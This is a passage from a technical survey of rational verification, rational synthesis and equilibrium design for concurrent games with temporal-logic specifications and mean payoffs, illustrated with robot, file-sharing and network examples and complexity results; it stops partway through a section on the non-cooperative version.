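# Rational synthesis and its alternatives: repairing concurrent games in which no equilibrium meets a temporal-logic specification

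## What a concurrent game is and what it means for no solution to exist

A concurrent game is a mathematical model of several components, each pursuing its own payoff. At every step, all the components choose an action at the same time, and their combined choices determine what happens next. The components might be delivery robots on a shared floor, cars at a crossing, or programs that exchange files over a network. Game theorists have studied such games since Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s. Computer scientists use them to model systems whose parts belong to different owners and so have no common purpose.

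The designer of such a system usually has a requirement for the whole, for instance that the robots do not keep colliding. In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, the designer writes this requirement as a temporal-logic formula, called a specification, and an algorithm searches the system's possible behaviours for a violation. In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argued that this check is poorly suited to systems whose components serve different owners, because some behaviours that are possible in principle never occur, since no self-interested component would play its part in them. Najib's *Examining Games and a Way to Repair Them* gives the example of cars at a crossing, which could all drive on and crash, although each would rather do something else. A designer who ignores self-interest will also miss behaviour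 that it produces. For example, bidders on the auction site eBay, where every auction has a deadline, wait until the last possible moment to bid, and this behaviour can be explained only by their strategic concerns.

Wooldridge and colleagues therefore proposed to examine a system's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A game may have no Nash equilibrium, or some or all of its equilibria may violate the specification. The designer then has to announce one component's behaviour in advance, pay or tax the players, or change their goals or moves. Which of these changes can help depends on how the game fails.

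### The arena and the players' strategies

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) builds its games on an arena, which has finite sets of players, actions and states, including a starting state. A transition function maps each state and each combination of the players' actions to a single next state, and a labelling lists the basic facts true in each state. For two robots on a grid, a state records both positions, an action is a direction of travel, and the fact "meet" is true when the positions are the same. Turn-based games are the special case in which only one player has a real choice in each state.

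A strategy is a finite-state machine with a start state, a rule for moving between internal states after observing every player's actions, and an action attached to each state. The machine can be any finite size, and the definition assumes that every player observes the whole course of play. In the file-sharing example from *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009), a player following tit for tat uploads at the first step and then copies the other player's previous action. This strategy needs two internal states, "upload" and "do not upload".

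A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. Since the arena and the machines are deterministic, a profile produces exactly one run, the infinite sequence of states and joint actions that occurs when every player follows their strategy. The arena and the machines together have finitely many configurations, so the run must eventually revisit one and repeat the same cycle forever. Two tit-for-tat players are in their cycle from the start, both uploading at every step.

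### Specifications, payoffs and equilibrium

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. To "and", "or" and "not" it adds the operators X ("in the next state") and U ("until"), from which one can define F ("eventually") and G ("always"). The formula G ¬crash means that the system never enters a crash state. GF download means that a download happens again and again without end. LTL is expensive to check, so many results concern a fragment with the name GR(1), general reactivity of rank 1, whose formulas all have the shape

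(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ),

where each ψ and each φ is a plain combination of basic facts about one state. If the conditions on the left each recur forever, then so must those on the right. Najib illustrates the shape with two kinds of request and an acknowledgement: if both requests keep coming, acknowledgements keep coming too. A formula of this shape is blind to any finite opening of the run, which is why GR(1) cannot in general express "never crash", only "do not go on crashing forever".

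For the payoffs, each player has an integer weight for every state. A run turns these into an infinite sequence of numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, … for that player, and the payoff is the mean payoff, the long-run average per step:

mp(r) = lim inf (n → ∞) of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n.

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has mean payoff 1/2, and 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, … has mean payoff 3/4. The formula uses the lower limit because the averages of some sequences never converge. If a run ends in a repeating cycle, its averages converge to the average over that cycle. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) point out in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* that the mean payoff does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. A player can lose a million in the first thousand steps and end with the same mean payoff as one who lost nothing. Mean payoff therefore suits systems meant to operate indefinitely,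 such as a server or a delivery route, but is a poor measure when one-off losses matter.

Write payᵢ(σ) for the payoff of player i on the run that the profile σ produces. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy σ′ᵢ of that player,

payᵢ(σ) ≥ payᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the unchanged strategies of everybody else. Two tit-for-tat players who each want to download forever are in equilibrium, because each already gets all it wants. The definition covers only deviations by one player at a time, so two players who could both gain by switching together may still be in equilibrium.

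### Two robots and a middle column

The running example of Gutierrez and colleagues has two robots on a grid of three columns and two rows. Write (x, y) for the square in column x and row y, counting from zero. Robot A starts at (0,0) and has to visit (0,0) and (2,1) in alternation, forever. Robot B starts at (2,0) and alternates between (2,0) and (0,1). A robot moves one square at a time in any direction, like a king in chess, and it may not stand still. Every move costs one unit of energy. Arriving at the target corner after visiting the other one earns 3. A move therefore pays −1, or 2 if it completes a delivery. (In this example the rewards sit on moves, where the definition puts them on states, but a designer can convert one into the other by letting the state record the last move.)

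The two corners of a robot's route are two columns apart, so a delivery takes at least two moves. Two moves earn −1 + 2 = 1, so the highest average any strategy can achieve is 1/2 per step. Neither robot can affect the other's payoff, because they do not block each other and sharing a square carries no penalty. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when both robots average 1/2.

The two shortest routes, through (1,0) and through (1,1), give the same payoff. Suppose robot B always crosses through (1,1). If robot A always crosses through (1,0), both average 1/2 and they never share a square. If robot A also always crosses through (1,1), both still average 1/2, but they meet there at every second step. Both are equilibrium runs, and only the designer, who wants to avoid collisions, prefers the first.

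The designer's specification is ¬GF meet, which means that the robots do not meet infinitely often. It also fits the GR(1) form, as GF meet → GF false. Many more equilibrium runs satisfy it. For example, robot A could take three moves over its first crossing, from (0,0) through (1,0) and (1,1) to (2,1), and then continue at full speed. After that, robot A is in a corner whenever robot B is in the middle column, so they never meet whichever squares they cross, and the one wasted unit of energy does not affect the long-run average. But the robots have no reason to choose any of these runs over the bad one. Gutierrez and colleagues remove the bad runs with small extra payments for one of the two routes.

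### The questions and where they came from

Wooldridge and colleagues named the basic questions. E-Nash is the question of whether, for a given game and formula φ, some Nash equilibrium produces a run that satisfies φ. A-Nash is whether every Nash equilibrium produces such a run, and Non-Emptiness is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium at all. Together, these questions make up rational verification. If E-Nash allowed any strategy profile, not only Nash equilibria, it would be ordinary model checking, the standard method of formal verification. An algorithm for E-Nash also solves A-Nash, since φ holds on every equilibrium run exactly when ¬φ holds on none.

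Rational synthesis is the constructive counterpart. Fisman and colleagues start from LTL formulas alone, one objective φ₀ for the system and one for each agent in its environment. The task is to produce a strategy for the system and one for each agent such that the resulting run satisfies φ₀ and the agents' strategies form an equilibrium once the system's strategy is fixed. The equilibrium condition does not cover the system, because the designer controls it and it will not deviate. In their file-sharing example, each of two agents wants to download forever, and can do so only while the other uploads. No strategy guarantees this against a hostile partner. But if one agent announces and sticks to tit for tat, the partner can reach its own objective only by letting the first agent reach its objective as well.

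The field grew out of synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. Alonzo Church posed this older problem, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner formulated it for LTL. In their version, the system has to succeed whatever its environment does. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger relaxed this requirement for a setting with exactly three players, one of them a fair scheduler. Fisman and colleagues stated the general problem in 2010, assuming that the agents accept the equilibrium the designer suggests. Orna Kupferman, Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi followed with a non-cooperative version, as Brice (2026) recounts in the survey *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*. Wooldridge and colleagues published their paper on rational verification in 2016. Members of that group had already used taxes to steer players away from bad equilibria in Boolean games, which last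 a single round. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to infinite games with mean payoffs. They called it equilibrium design, after mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to make rules under which self-interested people bring about a desired result. They explicitly offered it as a way forward when rational synthesis or verification has no solution.

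Brice uses the term "rational verification" differently, to mean checking whether one player's fixed strategy guarantees a result against every rational response of the others. The two problems are closely related, but in the version of Wooldridge and colleagues no player represents the system.

### Four ways for a game to disappoint its designer

"No solution" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

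In some games, no run of the arena satisfies the specification. If the specification requires robot A to remain in its corner forever, for example, no strategies can satisfy it, because the rules forbid standing still. Model checking detects this case without considering payoffs. Money cannot repair it. Gutierrez and colleagues observe that a designer with unlimited funds can always induce the players to satisfy the specification, provided that some run satisfies it. If none does, the designer has to change the moves or give up the specification.

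A second possibility is that satisfying runs exist but the game has no Nash equilibrium. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) works through the single-round version, in which the loser would always have done better to show the other side. Repeating the game does not produce an equilibrium if the strategies are deterministic machines. Suppose one player earns 1 at each step where the coins match and the other earns 1 at each step where they differ. A player who knows the opponent's machine can compute its next coin and so has a reply that averages 1. In an equilibrium both players would therefore have to average 1, but only one of them earns 1 at each step. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) places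 a matching-pennies state in front of another game to construct games whose equilibria exist only under chosen conditions.

Letting players randomise gives matching pennies an equilibrium, but it does not guarantee one in every concurrent game with mean payoffs. Ummels and Wojtczak show this with a two-player game in which the first player can secure any expected payoff below 1 by making a risky move with a tiny probability at each step. Any equilibrium would have to give the first player exactly 1 and the second player −1, but the second player always has a reply that brings more than −1. Whether a Nash equilibrium exists is also decidable for deterministic strategies but undecidable for randomised ones. That is a good reason to stay with deterministic machines, even though this loses some equilibria. Simultaneous choice can rule out an equilibrium, whereas turn-based games with mean payoffs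 always have one in deterministic finite-state strategies.

If a game has no equilibria, the answer to A-Nash is "yes" for every formula, even a contradictory one, because there is no equilibrium run to violate it. A designer who checks only A-Nash could mistake an unstable system for one that meets its specification. The definition of a successful strong repair therefore requires that an equilibrium exist and that every equilibrium satisfy the specification.

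A game may also have equilibria, none of which satisfies the specification. In the robot example, the designer might want the middle column to stay clear from some point on, perhaps so that people can walk through. The robots can keep it clear if each shuttles up and down its own side of the grid, but each then averages −1. Either could get 1/2 by going back to deliveries, and every delivery goes through the middle. No equilibrium therefore keeps the column clear, and the answer to E-Nash is "no". Here the designer's goal conflicts with the players' rewards, so changing the rewards is an obvious thing to try.

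Finally, a game can have both good and bad equilibria, as the robots' game does under the original specification. Wooldridge and colleagues modelled a file-sharing game with the same structure, in which a player cannot upload and download in the same step. They analysed it with EAGLE, a prototype program that checks whether given strategies form an equilibrium. If both players only ever try to download, neither receives anything, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In another equilibrium, both keep receiving files forever. The game has infinitely many equilibria, all of one of these two types.

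Bad equilibria matter less when somebody can coordinate the players. Fisman and colleagues give the example of technical standards. A programmer who implements a published protocol tends to assume that everybody else implements it too, and has no reason to depart from it if it is an equilibrium. The designer then needs only a weak implementation, which is a change to the game that ensures at least one good equilibrium exists. When nobody can tell the players which equilibrium to expect, the designer needs a strong implementation, which ensures that all the equilibria are good. The robots that meet every second step show why, since each is already doing as well as it possibly can and has no reason to change its strategy.

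### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists classify such questions by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that may guess, such as one that guesses a route and then checks it. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ, also lets the guessing algorithm consult, at any point, an oracle that solves an NP problem in one step. The question "is there a payment scheme under which no bad equilibrium exists?" has this form, because the search for a scheme contains a search for a bad equilibrium. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. 2EXPTIME allows time up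 to two to the power of two to the power of a polynomial. Each class contains the ones before it. The complete problems of a class are the hardest ones in it, because a fast program can translate any other problem in the class into each of them.

LTL model checking, which ignores players' interests, is PSPACE-complete. E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete when the specification and the players' goals are all LTL formulas, because the algorithm must also work out which goals a player could enforce against the rest. For games with mean-payoff players, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that E-Nash is only PSPACE-complete for LTL specifications, the same as model checking, and NP-complete for GR(1) specifications.

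Some of these classes may be equal. P versus NP was still open in November 2026 (Fortnow, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*), and nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. Of these classes, only 2EXPTIME is provably larger than P. The classes also describe worst cases. Brice cautions that they give a partial view of practical difficulty, since people often run exponential-time algorithms, sometimes even when a polynomial-time one exists but is slow on small inputs or awkward to program.

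## Checking whether an equilibrium meets the specification

E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some Nash equilibrium satisfies the specification. Strategies are finite-state machines, and a program cannot try every combination of them because there are infinitely many. However, a theorem characterizes the equilibrium runs in terms that don't involve strategies. A program can therefore search the finite graph of the game for a suitable run and construct the strategies afterwards.

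### Punishment values

Suppose the players are following a run and one of them deviates. The others can then ignore their own payoffs and play only to minimize the deviator's. The punishment value of player i in state s, written punᵢ(s), is the highest payoff that player i can secure from s when the others play this way.

The players move at the same time, but their machines are deterministic, so a deviating player i can predict the others' actions and choose the best reply. Ummels and Wojtczak therefore compute the value in a turn-based game where, in each state, the other players first choose a joint action, and player i then sees it and chooses its own. Both sides have optimal memoryless strategies in this game, so the other players need only one fixed joint action for each state to punish player i.

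For example, suppose two network operators decide at every step whether to carry each other's traffic. Each earns 2 if both carry it and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that operator earns 3 and the other earns 0. The state records the last pair of choices. An operator whose partner always refuses does best by refusing too, so the punishment value is 1 in every state.

### The theorem and its proof

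Take a run π that ends in a repeating cycle, as every run of finite-state machines does. At any step, a player i who changes only its own action can reach certain next states. The run π is an equilibrium run exactly when

punᵢ(t) ≤ payᵢ(π)

for every player i and every state t that player i can reach in this way at some step of π. Ummels and Wojtczak proved a version for deterministic strategies with unlimited memory, and Gutierrez and colleagues proved it for finite-state machines.

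If both operators carry traffic forever, each averages 2. Refusing once gives an operator 3 on that step but leads to a state with punishment value 1, so this is an equilibrium run. If one operator always carries and the other always refuses, the first averages 0 and could secure 1 by refusing, so this is not an equilibrium run.

To prove the first direction, suppose that player i can deviate at some step to a state t whose punishment value exceeds player i's payoff on the run. Player i can follow the original strategy up to that step, deviate, and then play the best reply to the other players' machines from t onwards. By the definition of the punishment value, this reply gives player i at least punᵢ(t). The finitely many steps before t do not affect the mean payoff, so player i gains by being the only player to change strategy, and the run is not an equilibrium run.

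Conversely, suppose that no such deviation exists. Gutierrez and colleagues build an equilibrium by giving each player a machine that records the current position on the run, the current state of the game, and the first player to deviate, if any. While nobody has deviated, each machine plays its part in the run. Once player j deviates, all the other machines switch to the punishing strategy against j, which holds j to at most the punishment value of the state j has reached. By assumption, this is no more than j would have received on the run, so j gains nothing. The machines don't have to handle two players deviating at once, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by a single player.

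The construction does not require that the punishers would want to punish, so an equilibrium may rest on threats that they would not carry out.

### From the theorem to a search

A program cannot compare punishment values with a payoff it does not yet know. It can, however, guess a threshold zᵢ between the two. On any equilibrium run, the largest punishment value that player i could reach by deviating will serve as zᵢ, so the program only has to try the punishment values of the game's states. The procedure has four steps:

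1. Compute the punishment value of every player in every state.
2. Guess a threshold zᵢ for each player i from that player's punishment values.
3. Delete every joint move that is insecure, meaning that some player i could turn it into a move to a state with a punishment value above zᵢ.
4. Search the remaining graph for a run from the starting state that satisfies the specification and pays every player i at least zᵢ.

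If any guess leads to a run, the answer is "yes", and the machines from the proof are the equilibrium strategies. Otherwise, the answer is "no". With n players and m states, there are at most mⁿ guesses.

In the third step, Gutierrez and colleagues delete states as well as moves, but their printed inequality is reversed. It selects the states whose punishment value is at or below the threshold, when it should select those above it. Deleting the insecure moves already cuts off the states above the threshold.

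In the robots' game, neither robot can hinder the other, so each has a punishment value of 1/2 in every state. The only possible threshold for each robot is therefore 1/2. The third step deletes nothing, and the search finds the run on which the robots cross through different squares.

The method for the fourth step depends on the specification. For an LTL formula φ, Gutierrez and colleagues add the condition that each player i's mean payoff is at least zᵢ. This gives a formula in an extension of LTL that can express long-run averages. Model checking for this extension takes polynomial memory, as it does for LTL.

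For GR(1), linear programming is enough. A GR(1) formula holds if one of its left-hand conditions stops recurring or if all its right-hand conditions recur. Each linear program has a variable xₑ ≥ 0 for each edge e of the remaining graph, representing how often the repeating cycle uses e. The cycle must enter each state as often as it leaves it and use at least one edge. For each player i, the sum of xₑ · (wᵢ(e) − zᵢ) over all edges must be at least 0, where wᵢ(e) is player i's weight in the state that e leaves, so that the player's average weight over the cycle is at least the threshold zᵢ. One program also requires each right-hand condition to hold at some state on the cycle. For each left-hand condition, a further program requires the cycle to avoid every state that satisfies it.

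The chosen edges can satisfy these equations without forming a single connected cycle, so an implementation should solve the equations separately within each reachable part of the graph whose states can all reach one another.

Ummels and Wojtczak avoid computing exact punishment values by guessing the punishing strategies and working out how well each player can do against them. If the guess is poor, the resulting values are too high and the program deletes too many moves, so it can miss an equilibrium but won't report a false one.

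### Heads or tails

A single round of matching pennies, modelled with three states, shows how the procedure finds that no equilibrium exists. In the starting state, each player chooses heads or tails. If the choices match, the game moves to state A and stays there forever, where player 1 receives one unit per step and player 2 receives nothing. If they differ, the game moves to state B and stays there forever, with the payoffs reversed.

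In A and B the players can no longer affect the outcome, so the punishment values are the payoffs, which are 1 and 0 in A and 0 and 1 in B. In the starting state the value is 1 for both players, since each could win by choosing second.

Only two payoff outcomes are possible. If the run goes to A, player 2 receives 0 but could have reached B by changing its coin, and its punishment value there is 1. If the run goes to B, player 1 receives 0 but could have reached A, where its value is 1. Neither run meets the theorem's condition, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

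The procedure reaches the same result by trying four pairs of thresholds. Each player can turn the outcome into the one it wins, whatever the two coins show, so a threshold of 0 for either player makes all the opening moves insecure and leaves no run. With thresholds of 1 and 1, all the moves remain, but player 2's payoff in A and player 1's payoff in B are below the threshold.

In the randomised equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. Ummels and Wojtczak note that Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in randomised strategies whenever the arena has no cycles. Heads or tails is essentially such a case, because nothing happens after the first move.

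### Payoffs that only infinite memory can reach

The procedure looks for repeating runs, the only kind that finite-state machines produce. These machines cannot produce some equilibria. Najib (2026) gives an example with one player and two states in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, a study of what groups of players can enforce. State s has payoff 0 and state u has payoff 1, and at each step the player may stay or move to the other state. Suppose the specification requires the run to visit s infinitely often.

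The player can average 1 by staying in u, so the payoff in any equilibrium must be 1. A finite-state machine ends in a cycle of some length ℓ. If that cycle includes s, its average payoff is at most 1 − 1/ℓ, so no finite-state equilibrium satisfies the specification. But a player with unlimited memory can stay in u for 2 steps, return to s, stay in u for 4 steps, then 8, and so on. After ten stays, the run is 2,056 steps long, and 2,046 of those steps have payoff 1. The average is then about 0.995, and it tends to 1 although the visits to s never stop.

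Najib proves that, for an LTL requirement and a single payoff, finite memory can guarantee any value below the best that unlimited memory achieves. Values closer to the best may require more memory. In the example, a payoff of 1 − 1/b requires at least b/2 memory states, so a payoff of 0.999 requires at least 500.

With two players, the same effect can make the linear programs for GR(1) misleading. Suppose state L gives the players payoffs of 2 and 0, state R gives them 0 and 2, and the players can wait in either. Every passage between L and R goes through a state that gives both players 0. Splitting the time equally between L and R solves the equations with a payoff of 1 for each player, because this solution leaves out the passages. But a run that repeats a fixed cycle through both states spends a fixed share of its time in the passages, so at least one player averages less than 1. Only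 a run that waits longer and longer in L and R achieves 1 for both.

Ummels and Wojtczak allow strategies with unlimited memory, whereas Gutierrez and colleagues do not, so their definitions can give different answers for the same game. In practice the difference is small. A designer who gets a "no" can lower the payoff requirement in the fourth step by a small ε and leave the third step unchanged. Any run this finds comes from strategies that no player can improve on by more than ε. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) shows that such approximate equilibria with finite memory always exist in turn-based games that combine mean payoffs with a temporal condition for each player. The result does not extend to games with simultaneous choices, because in heads or tails the loser can always gain a full unit.

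### How hard the check is

The table gives Gutierrez and colleagues' results for E-Nash and the results Najib lists for A-Nash in *Examining Games and a Way to Repair Them*.

| Players' goals | Specification | Some equilibrium satisfies it (E-Nash) | Every equilibrium satisfies it (A-Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE |
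| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | coNP |

The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Here the proof is an equilibrium run that violates the specification, together with the punishing strategies that support it.

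A player with an LTL goal either achieves it or does not, so the procedure guesses which players achieve their goals instead of guessing thresholds. Only the losers need to be deterred. To check whether the other players can stop a player, Najib's procedure first turns each goal into an automaton, a machine that reads the run and keeps track of the goal. The number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal. For a GR(1) goal, Gutierrez and colleagues need only two counters. One cycles through the left-hand conditions, advancing whenever its current condition holds, and the other does the same for the right-hand conditions. A counter completes infinitely many rounds exactly when all its conditions hold infinitely often, so the program can find, in polynomial time, the states in which the other players can defeat the goal. If the specification is also in GR(1), the running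 time is exponential only in the number of players.

For mean payoffs, Ummels and Wojtczak studied a closely related problem: whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies between given bounds. With deterministic strategies this is NP-complete, even for turn-based games in which all rewards are 0 or 1. They prove hardness by encoding a logical formula as a game. One player, the walker, cycles through the formula's clauses forever, picking a variable or a negated variable from each. Each variable also has a player, who misses a reward when the walker picks the variable and may end the game when the walker picks its negation. Ending the game gives this player a reward of 1 per step forever and the walker nothing. If the walker picks both a variable and its negation, that variable's player has a reason and an opportunity to end the game. The walker can therefore receive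 1 per step in an equilibrium only by choosing consistently, and consistent choices make the formula true. Brice notes that the problem remains NP-hard when the only bound is an upper limit on one player's payoff.

The problem is easier when the game gives rewards only in states it can never leave, as in heads or tails. Ummels and Wojtczak solve this case in polynomial time for deterministic strategies.

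With unrestricted randomised strategies, no algorithm can solve the problem, even for turn-based games of this simple kind. The proof turns any two-counter machine into a game with 14 players. One player represents a counter value of n by making a certain move with probability 1/2ⁿ, so adding one to the counter halves the probability. Other players gain by quitting as soon as a probability is wrong. The game has an equilibrium in which the first player's expected payoff is at least 0 exactly when the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine does so. If each player's probabilities depend only on the current state, the problem is decidable in PSPACE.

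### Equilibria that satisfy the most players

An equilibrium may satisfy the specification and still leave most players' goals unmet. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, looked for better equilibria in games where each player has a yes-or-no goal. One problem is to decide whether some equilibrium satisfies at least a given number of players. Another is to decide whether some equilibrium is Pareto optimal, which here means that no run of the game, equilibrium or not, satisfies all the same players and at least one more.

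The counting problem takes polynomial time if each player wants to visit a certain set of states infinitely often, but it is NP-complete if each player wants to reach a set of states, to avoid one, or to visit one only finitely often. The same bounds hold for the simpler problem of finding an equilibrium in which certain players win and certain others lose, so requiring many winners makes the search no harder in these cases. Pareto optimality may be harder. For the three NP-complete kinds of goal, Bhaduri gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time with an oracle for NP problems, but leaves open whether a simpler method exists.

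Bhaduri's players see the states but not one another's actions, so they may notice a deviation without knowing who is responsible. The punishment argument then needs a more elaborate construction, the suspect game from *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*. At each step, one player, Eve, proposes a joint action, and the other, Adam, chooses the next state. If it is not the state that Eve's proposal leads to, the suspects are the players who could have caused the change alone. Further deviations can rule out some of them. Eve needs a single response that leaves no remaining suspect better off than on the original run.

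### What EVE can check

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, is an open-source program that performs the check for players with LTL goals. The user describes the system as a collection of independent components in the Simple Reactive Modules Language. EVE decides whether an equilibrium exists and whether some or all equilibria satisfy a given LTL formula. Unlike EAGLE, it can also construct the strategies. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), which presents EVE's algorithms, lists only two other tools for reasoning about temporal-logic properties of equilibria, PRALINE and MCMAS.

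One difference between EVE and these tools is that EVE's strategies depend on the players' actions rather than on the states the game has visited. This matters because engineers often shrink a model before checking it by merging states with the same behaviour. If strategies could depend on which of the merged states the game had visited, the smaller model might have different equilibria. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) develops EVE's model of strategies and shows that it isn't needed to avoid this problem in two-player games with temporal-logic goals.

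EVE cannot check the robots' game as it stands, because the robots maximise an average and EVE's players have LTL goals. A user could give each robot the goal of making deliveries infinitely often, but a robot that delivers less and less often would satisfy that goal just as fully as one that always takes the shortest route. The new game would therefore have equilibria that the original one lacks.

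### Reading the answers

To find out which of the four situations a game is in, a designer can start with ordinary model checking, which shows whether any run satisfies the specification φ. If one does, the designer can run the procedure with a formula that is always true to check whether the game has any equilibrium. Heads or tails has no equilibrium, so it fails this check even if the specification requires only A, which the players can easily reach.

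If the game has an equilibrium, the designer runs E-Nash for φ. If the answer is no, every equilibrium violates the specification, as when the robots have to keep the middle column clear. If the answer is yes, the designer runs E-Nash again for ¬φ. A second yes means that some equilibria satisfy the specification and others violate it, as when the robots only have to stop meeting. A no means that every equilibrium satisfies it, so the game needs no repair.

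A failed search also gives the designer a first idea of how strongly the current rewards work against the specification. With the middle column clear, each robot averages −1, which is 3/2 below the threshold of 1/2.

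## Fixing one component's strategy in advance

A designer who programs one of the components can repair the game without changing its rules or payoffs by announcing that component's strategy before play begins and keeping to it. The component becomes the leader, and the other players are followers, who choose their strategies knowing the leader's. In *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis*, Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016) call the leader player 0 and define a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium as a strategy profile in which no follower can gain by changing strategy alone. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also 0-fixed, but a 0-fixed equilibrium may give the leader a payoff that it could improve by changing its own strategy.

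In cooperative rational synthesis, which Fisman and colleagues proposed, the designer looks for a leader's strategy under which at least one equilibrium among the followers satisfies the specification φ. The non-cooperative version requires a strategy under which every equilibrium among the followers satisfies φ. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016) introduced this version in *Synthesis with rational environments* because rational agents need not follow the strategies a designer suggests when others are just as good for them. Sometimes the designer cannot suggest strategies at all.

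### What an announcement can change

Recall the two network operators who decide at every step whether to carry each other's traffic. Each earns 2 when its partner carries and another 1 when it refuses. Now suppose that operator A's lines are congested, so that refusing earns A 5 instead of 1. The payoffs per step, with A's first, are:

| | B carries | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A carries | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
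| A refuses | 7, 0 | 5, 1 |

The designer wants both operators to carry at the same step again and again, but no Nash equilibrium achieves this. B's punishment value is still 1, and A's has risen to 5. Let a and b be the shares of steps in the repeating cycle at which A and B carry. A averages 2b + 5(1 − a), which is at least 5 only if 2b ≥ 5a. B averages 2a + (1 − b), which is at least 1 only if 2a ≥ b. Together these give 4a ≥ 2b ≥ 5a, so a and b are both 0, and both operators end up refusing forever in every equilibrium.

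If the designer runs operator A, it can announce that A will play tit for tat, copying B's previous choice. Over a repeating cycle, A then carries exactly as often as B, so B averages 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b. B reaches the maximum of 2 only by carrying at every step of the cycle. All of B's best responses therefore satisfy the specification, and the announcement also solves the non-cooperative version. The drawback for the designer is that A averages 2 instead of 5.

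Suppose the designer controls robot A and wants the two robots to stop meeting. Committing A to a strategy in advance can achieve this without lowering A's average. Robot A announces that it will check robot B's position whenever it leaves a corner. If B is in the middle column, A crosses in two moves. Otherwise, A crosses in three, using both squares of the middle column. Robot B reaches its maximum average of 1/2 only if, from some point on, it makes every crossing in two moves and so alternates between a corner and the middle column. After at most one more slow crossing, A is in a corner whenever B is in the middle column. The robots never meet again, and A also averages 1/2, since it crosses slowly only finitely many times.

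But robot A cannot keep the middle column clear, whatever strategy it announces, because robot B would still do better by making deliveries. In any game, the leader cannot bring about a run that gives a follower less than its punishment value.

Heads or tails, which has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, shows both effects. If player 1 announces heads, player 2 shows tails and the game goes to state B, so the announcement produces a stable outcome. If the specification requires state A, however, player 1 is the wrong component to control, because player 2 will always show the opposite side.

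### Solving the cooperative version

Condurache and colleagues give an algorithm for turn-based games in which each player has a yes-or-no goal. Their example has three states. In state 1, the follower may wait or move to state 2. In state 2, the leader may wait or move to state 3, where the game stays forever. The leader wants to visit state 2, and the follower wants to visit state 3. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

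1. For each follower, compute the winning set, the states from which that follower can achieve its goal even if everybody else, including the leader, plays against it. In the example this is only state 3, since the leader could wait in state 2 forever.
2. Write down a condition for each follower: either the run achieves the follower's goal or it never enters the follower's winning set. A run that violates this condition passes through a state where the follower could have abandoned its strategy and won.
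3. Search the graph for a run that satisfies all these conditions and the leader's goal. The example has two kinds. The follower moves to state 2, and the leader either stays there or eventually moves on to state 3.
4. Build the strategies from the run as for E-Nash, with all the others punishing any follower who deviates.

The condition in the second step works for goals of reaching a state and for goals that do not depend on any finite prefix of the run. If a follower wants to avoid certain states forever, the run must instead either avoid them or stay outside the winning set until it first enters one of them.

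When the goals are to avoid certain states, the search is NP-complete. Condurache and colleagues prove hardness with a game in which the leader sets each variable of a logical formula to true or false, and each clause has its own follower. If the leader's choices make a clause true, the run passes through a state that the clause's follower had to avoid. Each follower in turn may then end the game in a state that is bad for the leader and harmless to the followers. A follower who has already failed gains nothing by ending the game, but one who has not failed would save its goal. The leader can therefore succeed exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

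For mean payoffs, a designer can reuse the E-Nash procedure after setting the leader's weights to 0 in every state. The leader then never gains by deviating, so the Nash equilibria of the altered game are exactly the 0-fixed equilibria of the original. In the congested network, the procedure finds the run on which both operators always carry, and constructs strategies in which A refuses forever once B has refused. Conversely, adding a leader who has no choices turns any E-Nash problem into a cooperative one. The two problems therefore have the same complexity. Both are PSPACE-complete for LTL specifications and NP-complete for GR(1).

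### Why the non-cooperative version is harder

The two versions differ in one quantifier:

- Cooperative: there is a σ₀ and there are σ₁, …, σₖ such that the followers are in equilibrium given σ₀ and the run satisfies φ.
- Non-cooperative: there is a σ₀ such that for all σ₁, …, σₖ, if the followers are in equilibrium given σ₀, then the run satisfies φ.

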